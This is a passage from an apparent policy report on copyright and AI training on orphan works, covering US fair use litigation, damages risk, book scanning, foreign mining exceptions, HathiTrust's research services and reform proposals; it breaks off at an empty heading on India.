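The next important decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, traces the litigation to the Authors Guild's lawsuit against OpenAI in September 2023 and the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases were combined in Stein's court. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial.

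By early September the US Department of Justice had filed a statement supporting OpenAI. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* quotes the department's argument that rules which make AI harder to develop threaten national security. The government also argued that only the largest companies could afford licence fees, and that the fees would mostly benefit old media companies with large archives. This second argument has some force for newspapers but little bearing on orphan works, which no developer, large or small, can license.

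On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side. OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including the government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that it left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thinks that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The same distinction applies to scanned books. Building a service that looks up pages of *Canal Towns of Ohio* and repeats them to users has a much weaker claim to fair use than training a model on the book.

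The main legal dispute is over how much the older cases still count. Stein has to follow *HathiTrust* and *Google*, but not *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or *Ross*, because the court that decided the first two hears appeals from his. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that Google's book search was a different kind of use and that the Supreme Court has since narrowed what counts as transformative. In 2023, the Court held that licensing Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. The Alliance thinks *Bartz* and *Kadrey* gave this decision too little weight.

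Matthew Sag, the Emory law professor who doubts that licensing can work at scale, disagrees. He argues in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that a model learns statistical patterns and ordinarily does not give anyone the original expression. He thinks courts should judge a model by what it produces in normal use, not by the fragments that researchers can extract with great effort. His brief formally supports neither party because he accepts that the facts could favour the copyright owners on some points, such as whether OpenAI bypassed a market for lawful copies.

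Both sides had finished their written arguments on fair use by 24 November, but the court still had to schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Kang notes that Stein had not yet certified the proposed class of book owners. The losing side is likely to appeal his decision.

### The four factors for *Canal Towns of Ohio*

Suppose a developer buys a used copy of Harriet Brandvold's 1962 monograph, scans it, removes the photographs and trains a general-purpose model on the text. The developer has searched for her heirs without success, but one of them later sues.

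The first factor, the purpose of the use, does not depend on whether the owner was missing. If the court follows *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, it will treat training as transformative and give little weight to the developer's profit motive. If it accepts the Copyright Alliance's view, the factor favours the heir.

The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favours the developer. *Canal Towns* is a published work of history, and copyright does not protect the facts in it. According to a 1975 Senate report, written while Congress was preparing the present Copyright Act, users may have more justification for copying a work that is out of print and unavailable through normal channels. The developer's case on this factor would be weaker for an orphaned novel, but the factor seldom decides a case.

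The third factor is the amount of the work used, and the developer has copied the whole text. The courts in *HathiTrust* and *Google* allowed this where the purpose required it, and training seems to require complete books. A court would also look at how much of the book reaches users, which is probably almost nothing for an obscure monograph.

An orphan work differs most from a book in print on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. *Canal Towns* has not earned any money since 1973, and a model that does not reproduce it cannot take sales from it. It is still unclear whether the lack of anyone to grant a licence helps the developer, and whether competition from machine-written books could hurt an owner who sells nothing.

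#### When nobody can grant a licence

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York held that photocopying of journal articles by an oil company's scientists was not fair use, partly because the company could easily have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center. The court reasoned that copying is less fair when the user has a ready way to pay for it than when there is none. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Atlanta applied similar reasoning to digital course readings at Georgia State University. It said that copying an extract probably did little harm to the book's value if the publisher had not offered a digital licence for that extract.

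An orphan work fits this reasoning well, since the developer could not have paid for a licence. But the Atlanta court inferred from the missing licence that the publisher had not thought one worth offering. Brandvold's heirs never made that decision, because they do not know they own the copyright. A court could still find that they lost nothing, but not on the ground that they had decided against offering a licence.

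The developer also has to prove its defence. If it never searched for owners, it cannot tell the court that no licence was available, and owners can turn up quickly once a lawsuit begins, as happened with Michigan's list of supposed orphans. Fair use does not require a search, but one may be useful evidence. For a large collection, the developer could search for the owners of a random sample of books. At $100 a book, 400 searches would cost $40,000 and would estimate the share of orphans to within about five percentage points. This would help in a class action over the whole collection, but it would not show that any particular book was an orphan.

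The argument that nobody can sell a licence for an orphan work matters most if the courts side with the publishers. Under *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, lost training fees do not count as market harm, so it hardly matters whether someone could have sold a licence. If a court instead accepts that there is a market for training licences, developers will have more trouble defending their use of the books in that market, such as HarperCollins's nonfiction backlist. Orphan works are outside it, so developers would have a stronger fair use defence for training on them than on most other in-copyright books.

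A licensing scheme for orphan works could remove this advantage. If Congress introduced extended collective licences that covered commercial training, a developer could easily pay to use *Canal Towns*, and a court following *Texaco* might count its failure to pay against fair use. Libraries had a similar worry when they opposed the Copyright Office's pilot scheme. Congress could avoid the problem by stating in the law that the existence of a licence does not affect fair use.

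#### Dilution and a book with no sales

Kang reports that at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs in the OpenAI case discussed market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and visibility to large numbers of AI-generated books. Authors Alliance, which supports wider access to authors' work, called this "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued that the *Bridgerton* novelist has no right to keep other people's romances off the market if they do not copy hers.

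Even if the publishers are right, Brandvold's heirs would have a weak claim, because the book has no sales for generated books to reduce. The fourth factor also covers a work's *potential* market, so the heirs could argue that they would have reissued the book as an e-book and that machine-written local histories will now make it hard to find. A reissue is possible, since Paul Heald found that many old books came back into print when authors regained their rights. But the loss would be small. If a reissue sold 50 copies a year at $6 and the heirs received 60% of the price, they would earn $180 a year. If generated books reduced those sales by 10%, the heirs would lose $18 a year.

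The heirs might do better if a court considered the harm to authors as a whole. *Canal Towns* helps train the model just as a bestseller does, and the model's output may reduce other writers' sales. Sag objects that copyright gives each owner rights in particular works, so it is poorly suited to compensating for collective harm. His objection is especially persuasive for orphan works, because the heirs would be suing over losses that fell entirely on other people.

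A developer that lawfully acquires an orphan work, trains a general model on it and prevents the model from reproducing its text therefore has a good fair use defence, probably a better one than it would have for a current novel. But no appeals court has yet ruled on training a generative model on books, and although the defence will probably succeed, the developer could have to pay a large sum if it fails.

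### What a lost case would cost

The expected award for one book can be written as:

Expected award = a × u × D

Here, a is the chance that the owner appears and sues, u is the chance that the court rejects the fair use defence, and D is the award if it does.

What the owner of an orphan work can recover depends on whether the work is registered. A parish history from 1985 has a copyright notice but was never registered, so its owner can recover only actual damages and any profits the developer made from the book, perhaps $50 in total. *Canal Towns of Ohio* counts as registered because Brandvold renewed it, so Brandvold's heirs can choose statutory damages. The 1% and 30% below are illustrative guesses.

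| | Unregistered parish history | *Canal Towns of Ohio* |
|---|---|---|
| Owner appears and sues (a) | 1% | 1% |
| Court rejects fair use (u) | 30% | 30% |
| Award (D) | $50 | $750 to $30,000 |
| Expected award per book | $0.15 | $2.25 to $90 |
| Expected total for 20,000 similar books | $3,000 | $45,000 to $1.8 million |

The figure for the parish history is probably too high, since few owners would pay a lawyer to recover $50. The heirs of *Canal Towns* could ask the developer to pay their legal fees, but the table excludes both those fees and the developer's own. If 1% of the owners of 20,000 registered orphan works sued separately and each case cost $50,000 to defend, the developer would spend $10 million on its own lawyers, more than it could expect to pay in damages.

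A class action would raise *a* to almost 100% for every book in the class. At $3,000 a book, roughly the amount in the *Bartz* settlement, 20,000 registered orphans would cost $60 million. With a 30% chance of losing, the expected cost is $18 million, or $900 a book. But one ruling on fair use would probably decide the outcome for the whole collection, so adding more books does not spread the risk the way insuring more houses does. The developer has a 70% chance of owing nothing and a 30% chance of owing $60 million.

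The class definition would matter a great deal, since the *Bartz* class excluded both of these books. Another court could approve a class that did not require an ISBN or an Amazon number, but including unregistered books would be harder because their owners' actual losses differ from book to book.

The risk also lasts a long time. An owner has three years to sue, but most federal appeals courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. An heir who learns in 2045 that a company scanned her grandmother's book in 2026 might still be able to sue.

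The value of u depends on how the developer got the book. Under *Bartz*, keeping a pirated copy in a permanent library is not fair use, regardless of whether training on the book is. If u rises to 100%, the expected award for *Canal Towns* in individual lawsuits rises to between $7.50 and $300, and a court might well find the infringement wilful. A developer can avoid this risk by buying the book.

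### Buying books and scanning them

In *Bartz*, one federal judge approved each step of buying a print book secondhand, scanning it, destroying it and training a model on the file. A company that does this does not have to find the copyright owner, check whether the copyright has expired or work out whether the publisher or the author holds the digital rights. If used copies cost $10 each and scanning costs $16 a book, as it is thought to have cost Google, buying and scanning 100,000 books would cost $2.6 million, about a quarter of the staff cost of searching for their owners. Scanning may well cost less than $16, because a machine can feed loose pages much faster than a person can turn bound ones.

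This route works only if the developer can buy the books. A developer who wants any 100,000 good books from the 1950s can probably find them, but the most obscure orphans may not be for sale anywhere. Corliss printed only 1,200 copies of *Canal Towns*, and many of the surviving copies will be in libraries. A developer could borrow one and return it after scanning, as Google did with its libraries' books, but it could not argue, as Anthropic did, that the file merely replaced a paper copy. It would have to rely on the purpose of the scan, and its position would be stronger if it used the file only for training than if it kept the file in a general library for its staff to read.

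Sag thinks Alsup was wrong to treat acquiring the books as a separate use, because it was part of a single training process. In his view, pirated copies matter under the fourth fair use factor if the developer bypassed a real market for lawful ones. Publishers generally did not sell digital collections for training at the time, so he would ask whether buying and scanning millions of print books was a reasonable alternative. Anthropic's purchases suggest that it was, at least for a rich company.

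Under Sag's approach, the fourth fair-use factor would hardly count against a developer that downloads a pirated scan of an orphan work. The only copies on sale are used, so the download deprives a bookseller of $10 but takes nothing from the author's heirs, who receive no money from used sales. Under *Bartz*, the same download could lead to statutory damages. Until an appeals court chooses between these approaches, a developer can protect itself by buying a used copy for $10.

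#### Destroying the paper copy

Many people dislike the idea of a company buying books to cut them up. In August 2026, Axios reported a call for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, to investigate AI companies for destroying books. Sag cites the article in his brief. Authors also complain that they receive no royalties from secondhand sales.

For most books the physical loss is small. Libraries and publishers regularly pulp unwanted copies, and destroying one paperback of a popular thriller doesn't stop anyone from reading it. But many orphan works had short print runs, so a company that buys in bulk may destroy one of the last copies of a parish history without noticing. The scan does not make up for the loss if the company keeps it on a private server and later deletes it, and the book is hard to reprint because nobody can find the copyright owner.

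The law unfortunately encourages the practice. Alsup thought it helped Anthropic that "the print original was destroyed", because the number of copies stayed the same. But destruction is probably not essential, since Google and HathiTrust's libraries kept the originals and the courts still found their scanning fair. A careful developer could check library catalogues before cutting a book and, if only a few copies are recorded, scan it without damaging it and give the original to a library. US copyright law allows the owner of a lawfully made copy to give it away, though the developer could then no longer argue that its file had replaced the original.

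### The European Union's mining exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, for example through a subscription or free online access. They must store the copies securely and may keep them to check their results. Copyright owners cannot opt out of this exception or override it by contract.

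Article 4 is for everyone else, including companies, and covers any purpose. It also requires lawful access, and users may keep copies only as long as they need them for mining. But rightsholders can opt out of this exception by expressly reserving the right to mine their works. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable, for example as an instruction in a website's code. For other works, the directive's preamble allows a contract term or a unilateral declaration.

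Article 4 allows mining unless the rightsholder reserves the work, which a missing owner will not do. A publisher with a legal department can quickly reserve its whole catalogue, but an heir who does not know she owns a copyright will do nothing, so the book stays open to mining by default. In the licensing market, by contrast, a developer can get the books that publishers actively manage but not the orphans. A developer that relied only on Article 4 might end up with a collection that over-represents orphans and other neglected books.

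The EU also treats orphan works differently depending on how they are used. Under the 2012 Orphan Works Directive, a public library must search diligently for the owner before it puts an orphan online for people to read. Under Article 4, a company can mine the same book for profit without searching. This has some logic, because people who read a book online might otherwise buy it, whereas mining ordinarily shows it to nobody. But the owner has no more chance to object than the French authors did in *Soulier and Doke*. The French scheme treated those authors' silence as consent, whereas mining relies on an exception that the EU's legislators adopted.

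Some orphan works may have a reservation anyway. A firm that bought part of a closed publisher's list might reserve every title on it, including books whose rights went back to their authors decades ago. The reservation would be invalid if the firm no longer held any rights in a book, but a developer could not tell this from the notice and would probably leave the book out. Many older books also have a general warning against reproducing any part of them. A warning from 1962 probably does not expressly reserve a kind of analysis unknown to its author, but a cautious developer might want a court to confirm this first.

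Two further uncertainties affect scanned books. The first is whether the exception covers the scanning itself, because the directive's definition of mining refers to text "in digital form" and a print book is not digital until someone scans it. A scan made solely for mining probably counts as a copy made for that purpose, but the directive does not say so directly. The second is whether mining includes training a generative model. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if Article 4 never applied to training. A Munich court nevertheless held in November 2025 that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, though memorisation is a bigger problem for famous songs than for obscure monographs.

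### The United Kingdom and Japan

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contracts cannot override this, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Researchers must acknowledge each work unless that is impractical, as it would be with a very large collection. A British university could therefore analyse the orphan works on its own shelves without searching for their owners. A company training a commercial model would have to search for the owners and apply to the Intellectual Property Office for a licence for each orphan work. The exception dates from 2014, and the government has considered widening it.

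The UK exception also forbids passing the copies to someone else without the copyright owner's permission. Nobody can give that permission for an orphan work, so each research group may have to scan the book again.

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work, for profit or not, for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. The article has no opt-out and no express requirement of lawful access. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Government guidance gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Under the same guidance, the exception also does not cover training intended partly to reproduce the creative expression in the training works.

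An orphaned book is a particularly easy case under this rule because nobody is selling it to data analysts. A developer in Japan can therefore train an ordinary model on it without using the country's licensing procedures for works whose owners are missing or do not respond. Those procedures are for people who want to publish the work or otherwise let an audience enjoy it.

| Law | Who may copy, and why | Main conditions | Owner can opt out |
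|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Anyone, for any purpose | A court weighs four factors afterwards | No |
| EU Article 3 | Research and cultural institutions, for scientific research | Lawful access, secure storage | No |
| EU Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Lawful access, no reservation | Yes |
| UK section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research | Lawful access, acknowledgement where practical | No |
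| Japan Article 30-4 | Anyone, if not to enjoy the work's expression | No unreasonable harm to the owner | No |

A company could try to exploit these differences by scanning its books and training its model in Japan. Each country's law ordinarily applies to the copies made there, so American statutory damages would not apply to a scan made in Tokyo. But if the company copied the scans to a data centre in Ohio, it would be making new copies under US law and would again have to rely on fair use. The same would be true if someone copied the finished model onto an American server and the model had memorised long passages from the books.

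## Sharing scanned books with researchers and other developers

A developer may be entitled to scan a book and train a model on it but not to give the scan to anyone else. Under US law, the copyright owner controls the distribution of copies as well as their making, and sending someone a file also makes another copy. Fair use could excuse both acts, but a court would judge the transfer separately from the training and would consider who received the file and what they could do with it. Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scans of print books partly because he saw no evidence that they had left the company.

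In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the appeals court let Google give each library digital copies of the books it had lent to Google. The libraries already owned those books and had agreed to use the files lawfully. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, went further by lending its scans to the public. Publishers sued, and the magazine Asterisk reports that the Archive lost in federal court in 2023 and again on appeal. Neither ruling settles whether a developer may pass scans to another developer that has never owned the books and would use the scans only for training.

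The UK's mining exception forbids sharing the copies without permission, and the EU's exceptions cover making copies but not publishing a dataset of them. Japan's law is more permissive. Article 30-4 allows use by any means, which appears to include giving a dataset to someone else for analysis.

If a book's copyright owner is known, a second developer can ask for permission to use an existing scan. Nobody can give permission to share a scan of the orphan work *Canal Towns of Ohio*, so the second developer has to find one of the surviving copies and scan it again. The libraries that supplied the books have the same problem. According to HathiTrust's *Copyright & Access*, a library's own staff and students may not read the in-copyright scans the library has contributed. A rightsholder can open a book to readers by filling in a form, but an orphan work has no known rightsholder to do this.

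Asterisk reports that about five million of the first seven million library books Google scanned were in copyright but out of print, including many orphan works.

### The cost of scanning the same books again

At Google's estimated $16 a book, a developer would pay $16 million to scan a million books, and rescanning HathiTrust's 19 million volumes would cost about $304 million. These figures are rough because Google borrowed its books for free and spread its equipment costs over a huge number of them. A small developer would have neither advantage, though it could save money by cutting off the bindings.

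A start-up with a few million dollars could therefore build a modest collection, but it could not easily pool its scans with those of other start-ups. If ten developers each scanned the same million books, they would spend $160 million in total, whereas one shared set would cost $16 million plus running costs. Tarkowski and colleagues see no social value in this repetition. They put Google's collection at 40 million books by 2024 and note that the company lists books among the training data for its Gemini models but does not say which ones.

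Scanning is only part of the work of preparing a collection of books. For *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024), Authors Alliance interviewed about 40 scholars and library staff. One scholar, who had bought tens of thousands of ebooks, estimated that removing the copy protection and cleaning the text took 1,000 hours. Scholars who study novels in languages other than English complained of poor text, because most American text-recognition software relies on patterns in English to guess unclear words. A developer who shared a cleaned collection would save others this work as well as the scanning.

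Some scholars could not get funding for scanning. One thought copyright was a major reason grant reviewers had refused, since other researchers would not be able to read the scans online. Funders who think this way will favour public-domain books, so fewer orphan works will be scanned.

### How the HathiTrust Research Center worked

HathiTrust kept in-copyright books on secure computers and let researchers run software there instead of giving them copies. The HathiTrust Research Center, based at Indiana University and the University of Illinois, began developing this service in 2011. At first it covered only books that were out of copyright. In September 2018 the Center opened the whole collection, then 16.7 million items, to computer analysis (HathiTrust, 2018). By 2024 the collection had passed 18 million volumes. Tarkowski and colleagues report that roughly 58% of these, or more than 10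 million, were in copyright. The true share is probably lower, because HathiTrust treats books of undetermined status as in copyright.

The rules allowed non-consumptive research, which the HathiTrust Research Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) defines as computer analysis in which the researcher does not read or display substantial portions of a protected book to understand what its author wrote. A portion was substantial if it could substitute for access to the book's expressive content. Researchers could check a passage to see whether their software had worked, but they could not read through a chapter.

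The simplest service was a set of web tools that counted and charted words. Researchers could also download a dataset listing how many times each word appeared on each page. It didn't preserve the order of the words, so nobody could reconstruct the page. Researchers who wanted to do more complex analysis needed a "data capsule", a virtual computer on the Center's machines.

A capsule had two modes. In maintenance mode the researcher could use the internet and install software but could not reach the books. Secure mode gave access to the books and cut off general internet access. The researcher ran the analysis, saved the results in a protected folder and asked to export them. Staff or software checked the files before releasing them. Only people at HathiTrust's member institutions could request the in-copyright books, and the Center checked that each request had a legitimate research purpose.

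A historian could have used a capsule to compare *Canal Towns* with thousands of other local histories and find when their authors stopped writing about canals and turned to railways. She could have taken away word counts, lists of place names and short extracts showing a word in context, but the HathiTrust Research Center did not let page images, recognised text, encrypted files or binary files leave a capsule.

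These rules made the service almost useless for building language models. A model's weights are normally a binary file, so a researcher who trained a model could not have exported it. The machines were also too small. HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Specifications and Usage Guide* lists a maximum of ten processors and 20 gigabytes of memory, roughly what a good laptop has. The Center could connect capsules to a supercomputer for big projects, but did not offer this as a regular service. The Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* also prohibited commercial use.

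The Center closed its services on 30 September 2026. Furlough (2024) explained in *Plans for the HathiTrust Research Center* that many member libraries had rarely used them and that HathiTrust wanted to spend the money on tools for more of its users. HathiTrust described the capsules in its *HTRC Transition FAQ* as the only way to analyse its in-copyright books by computer, and said it had not yet decided whether to offer anything similar. The word-count datasets are due to move to another host, but they don't help researchers who need full sentences.

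### The Public Interest Corpus and Transparent Books

A possible successor came out of the Public Interest Corpus, a planning project run by Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library with money from the Mellon Foundation. The project held workshops in Boston, New York and Oakland in 2025, and its final report appeared in April 2026. *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) summarises the report, which Dan Cohen, the head of the Northeastern library, co-wrote. He and his colleagues want libraries to supply books in bulk to academic and nonprofit researchers, including those training AI models. Students and the public would get more limited services, such as a search tool that helps them find a book to read.

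The legal basis is fair use, supported by the search-engine rulings and the two 2025 rulings on training. According to Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus*, the project should keep to non-commercial research and scholarship, and take extra care with old digitisation contracts, commercial uses of the results and independent researchers whose credentials are hard to verify. Commercial users can also rely on fair use, as *Bartz* showed, but keeping to non-commercial work keeps the project well away from the direct competition that defeated Ross Intelligence's fair use defence.

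Orphan works could enter the collection on the same terms as other books in copyright. Researchers would gain most from the orphan works, because no publisher can sell access to them.

How scanned books can be shared will depend heavily on the agreement that researchers sign. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus Update* (2025) reports that participants at the Oakland workshop wanted reproducible research, but that the organisers were also considering a ban on passing in-copyright text to anyone else. A central collection could reconcile these aims. A scholar in Texas who wanted to check a result from Boston could apply to the library for the same set of books instead of asking the Boston team for its files.

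In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave HathiTrust $5 million over five years for the Transparent Books project, which will put the plan into practice. HathiTrust will look after the books, Northeastern will develop tools for searching and mining them, and Authors Alliance will work on policy. According to the announcement, reproduced in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* (Cohen, 2026), the project will provide text and images at scale for academic and non-commercial uses, including "the creation of specialized language models". The partners still have to develop the legal principles that will govern access.

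The grant comes to about 26 cents for each of HathiTrust's 19 million volumes, which shows how much cheaper it is to reuse scans than to remake them. But $1 million a year also has to pay for better catalogue records, new search tools and consultation with authors. It will not cover the computing needed to train a large general model, so researchers will probably need their own funding for that.

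Long-term funding is another weakness. The planning team expected that members' contributions would need four or five years to cover most of the service's costs. HathiTrust closed the Research Center partly because many members hardly used it, so Transparent Books will have to attract more of them.

### Contracts with Google

Contracts, as well as copyright, can prevent libraries from sharing their scans. Google scanned many of the books in HathiTrust under contracts that restrict what the libraries may do with the files. These restrictions can apply even to books that are out of copyright. In September 2026 Penn Libraries, at the University of Pennsylvania, announced that it had signed a distribution agreement with Google. Its researchers could previously get text data for about 800,000 public-domain and openly licensed volumes. They can now get it for 6.6 million, once HathiTrust has approved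 their project and they have signed their own agreement.

Penn's researchers had therefore lacked access to 5.8 million volumes because there was no contract, even though copyright did not stop them from using the books. Howard-Sukhil argues that a library or company gets no new copyright in the United States by scanning an old work, but it can still control access to its files by contract.

Even if Congress reformed orphan works law to let everyone copy *Canal Towns*, a library with a Google scan might still need Google's agreement to distribute the scan. Tarkowski and colleagues suggest that governments could remove such obstacles or even compel owners of scans to share them. They doubt that Google would share its own scans voluntarily while they give it an advantage over competitors. Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* calls for new scanning deals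 to leave libraries free to combine their collections and provide access to them.

### Ebook licences and copy protection

Most ebooks come with terms that restrict copying, and many expressly prohibit mining or AI use, so developers may not be able to avoid scanning by buying ebooks instead. Lawyers generally think such terms override fair use in the United States, but the terms cannot override the EU's mining exception for research organisations.

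Libraries face similar terms when they subscribe to databases of journals and newspapers. Many publishers allow mining at no extra charge, but Howard-Sukhil's interviewees reported that others sell it as an add-on, typically for $18,000 to $30,000 a year per vendor. Some vendors cut off a whole campus if one researcher downloads too much. In 2021 a team studying Covid vaccine hesitancy had to retract an article because they had broken their university's licence by mining a news database.

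Copy protection adds a further restriction. Under a 1998 US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, breaking the encryption on an ebook is generally illegal even if the copying that follows is fair use. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. Since 2021, one exemption has let researchers at nonprofit universities break the protection on ebooks for text and data mining. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the 2024 version also lets researchers at other nonprofit universities use an existing collection. This was a useful step towards sharing, but the exemption doesn't cover companies or independent programmers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a request to extend the exemption from October 2027 to October 2030.

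Neither barrier affects *Canal Towns*, because it has no ebook edition. Both will matter more for future orphan works. If a novelist self-published a book only as a protected ebook in 2014 and can no longer be found, developers have no paper copy to scan.

### Competition and leaks

Tarkowski and colleagues argue that shared access would keep powerful models from being limited to the few companies able to digitise or license millions of books. Books are expensive to acquire but cheap to copy once scanned, so a common collection could save smaller developers a lot of money. Owners could opt out, though most books would probably stay in the collection.

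This argument holds for access to books, but a developer also needs computing power and skilled staff, and the largest companies have plenty of both. If the collection were open to everyone, those companies could use it too. Tarkowski and colleagues accept that most of the benefit might still go to a few large firms, and mention the possibility of making big commercial users pay into a fund for writers.

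Transparent Books is limited to non-commercial use, which excludes start-ups as well as Google. It could therefore narrow the gap between universities and companies, though it would not directly help new companies compete with established ones. Start-ups might benefit indirectly if a university published a model and allowed anyone to use it. Books supplied for scholarship could then end up supporting a commercial product. The library can make the university promise not to permit this, but it has no contract with a company that later downloads the model. The planning team recognised the problem and said that the data agreement must cover later uses of models as well as of the books.

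Authors have long worried about control of these scans. *In Authors' Suit Against Libraries, an Attempt to Wrest Back Some Control* (Howard, 2011) reports that when authors sued HathiTrust in 2011, they asked for the files to be taken out of the libraries' hands until Congress had set rules for digital libraries and orphan works. Congress has still not passed an orphan works law, so that remedy could have kept the scans from the libraries for 15 years so far.

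Their fear of leaks is now better supported. In March 2026, HathiTrust disclosed that a pirate site, Anna's Archive, was distributing 8.5 million items from its collection and offering a bounty for more (HathiTrust, 2026). HathiTrust believes that most are in the public domain in the United States. The University of Michigan Library found 1,308,601 of its own items on the site, of which 75,687, or about 6%, were copyrighted (*HathiTrust data obtained by and being made available on Anna’s Archive*, 2026).

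The files seem to have leaked in several ways. The smallest set may have come from undetected web scraping, and another appeared after an attack on HathiTrust's systems in June 2025. HathiTrust may have supplied the largest set itself through its ordinary service for researchers, but it did not know how the files later reached the pirates. That set contained only public-domain books, so the copyrighted books must have come from the scraping or the attack. HathiTrust did not link any of the leaks to the Research Center's capsules.

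Supplying files to approved researchers is therefore risky even when all of them sign an agreement, because a single copy could leak to the commercial developers the agreement was meant to exclude, and nobody could recall it. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Charge Anna's Archive with Copyright Infringement* reports on a lawsuit in which publishers say that Anna's Archive claims to have given fast access to its collection to companies in China, Russia and elsewhere, many of them developing language models.

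Leaks could also weaken the libraries' legal position. The appeals court that approved HathiTrust's search service in 2014 relied partly on its security measures, and publishers would certainly raise the 2025 attack in a new case. The owner of an orphan work would probably lose little money from a leak, but would not know about it and so could not ask anyone to take the file down.

Libraries can reasonably give away public-domain scans, as Harvard has done, because a leak would not harm a copyright owner. For in-copyright books, it would be safer to revive the capsule on much larger machines and let researchers train their models inside it. The library would have to let researchers take the weights out, which the Research Center never did, but it could first test whether the model reproduces long passages. Such tests can miss some memorised text, but a few pages of *Canal Towns* retained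 in a model would be a much smaller leak than the whole scan. The capsule would be expensive to run, and a start-up would still have to find and scan its own copy of a book.

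## Testing reform proposals on a batch of library books

Since 2025, officials and legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India have published proposals on copyright and AI training. Most barely mention orphan works, but all would affect what a developer can do with a book whose copyright owner cannot be found.

### What the proposals would do for missing owners

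#### The United States

In its May 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office considered compulsory licences, extended collective licences and opt-outs, and found little support for new licensing laws among commenters. It opposed a compulsory licence, partly because an industry soon comes to depend on the fixed terms, which makes them hard to undo. It thought making owners opt out conflicts with the principle that copying needs consent. It considered an extended collective licence less intrusive than a compulsory one, because a collecting society negotiates the price and owners can leave. But it recommended letting the licensing market develop first, and turning to extended licences only if the market fails for particular kinds of work.

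The Office mentions missing owners only briefly. It notes that collective licensing can help when owners are hard to find, and adds in a footnote that in 2015 it recommended extended licences for mass digitisation. It does not address whether orphan works already meet its test of market failure. They seem to, because nobody can sell a licence for an orphan work, however long Congress waits. The Office also does not consider the limitation on remedies that it drafted in 2015.

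The Office released the report as a "pre-publication version". According to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), the Office had not issued a final version by July 2025, after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Office.

#### The United Kingdom

The British government consulted on four options between December 2024 and February 2025. The levels of support below come from its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026. The last column shows what each option would mean for a company that wants to train a commercial model on an orphan work.

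| Option | Support | Effect on an orphan work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present law | 10% | The company needs an orphan works licence |
| Require a licence in all cases | 81% | The same, with stronger enforcement |
| Mining exception without an opt-out | Lowest of the four | The company may copy the book |
| Mining exception with an opt-out | 3% | The company may copy the book unless somebody has reserved it |

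Many of the 11,520 responses repeated or adapted template letters, so the percentages partly measure how well campaigners organised. One template argued that small creators are the least likely to reserve their rights. Missing owners are the extreme case, because they can't reserve theirs at all.

The government no longer prefers the exception with an opt-out. It plans to gather more evidence and consider alternatives, including a narrower exception for scientific research. Less than two weeks earlier, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) had urged the government to rule out the opt-out exception. The government mentions its orphan works licensing scheme only in passing, and notes that no extended collective licence currently operates in the UK. It does not discuss how a company could license thousands of orphan works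 for training.

#### The European Union

The European Parliament adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In it, Parliament asks the European Commission to act, but the resolution does not change the law. Members want voluntary collective licences for each sector, and they want the EU's intellectual property office to keep a list of works whose owners have refused to allow AI training on them. They oppose letting AI companies buy a global licence for a flat fee. They also want developers to list each copyrighted work they used, and courts to presume that a developer used a work if the developer does not properly disclose its sources.

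The resolution does not mention orphan works. A voluntary licence would leave them out, and their owners could not add them to the list of refusals. The disclosure rules could help an heir who already knows she owns a copyright, because she could look up her grandfather's book.

The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was reviewing the 2019 copyright directive and finishing a study of a registry of opt-outs. The registry would identify works by digital fingerprints of their content. This could suit scanned books, which have no website where an owner could post a machine-readable refusal. But a fingerprint cannot show whether the person who opted a book out owns the rights to it. The Commission does not mention orphan works either.

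#### India

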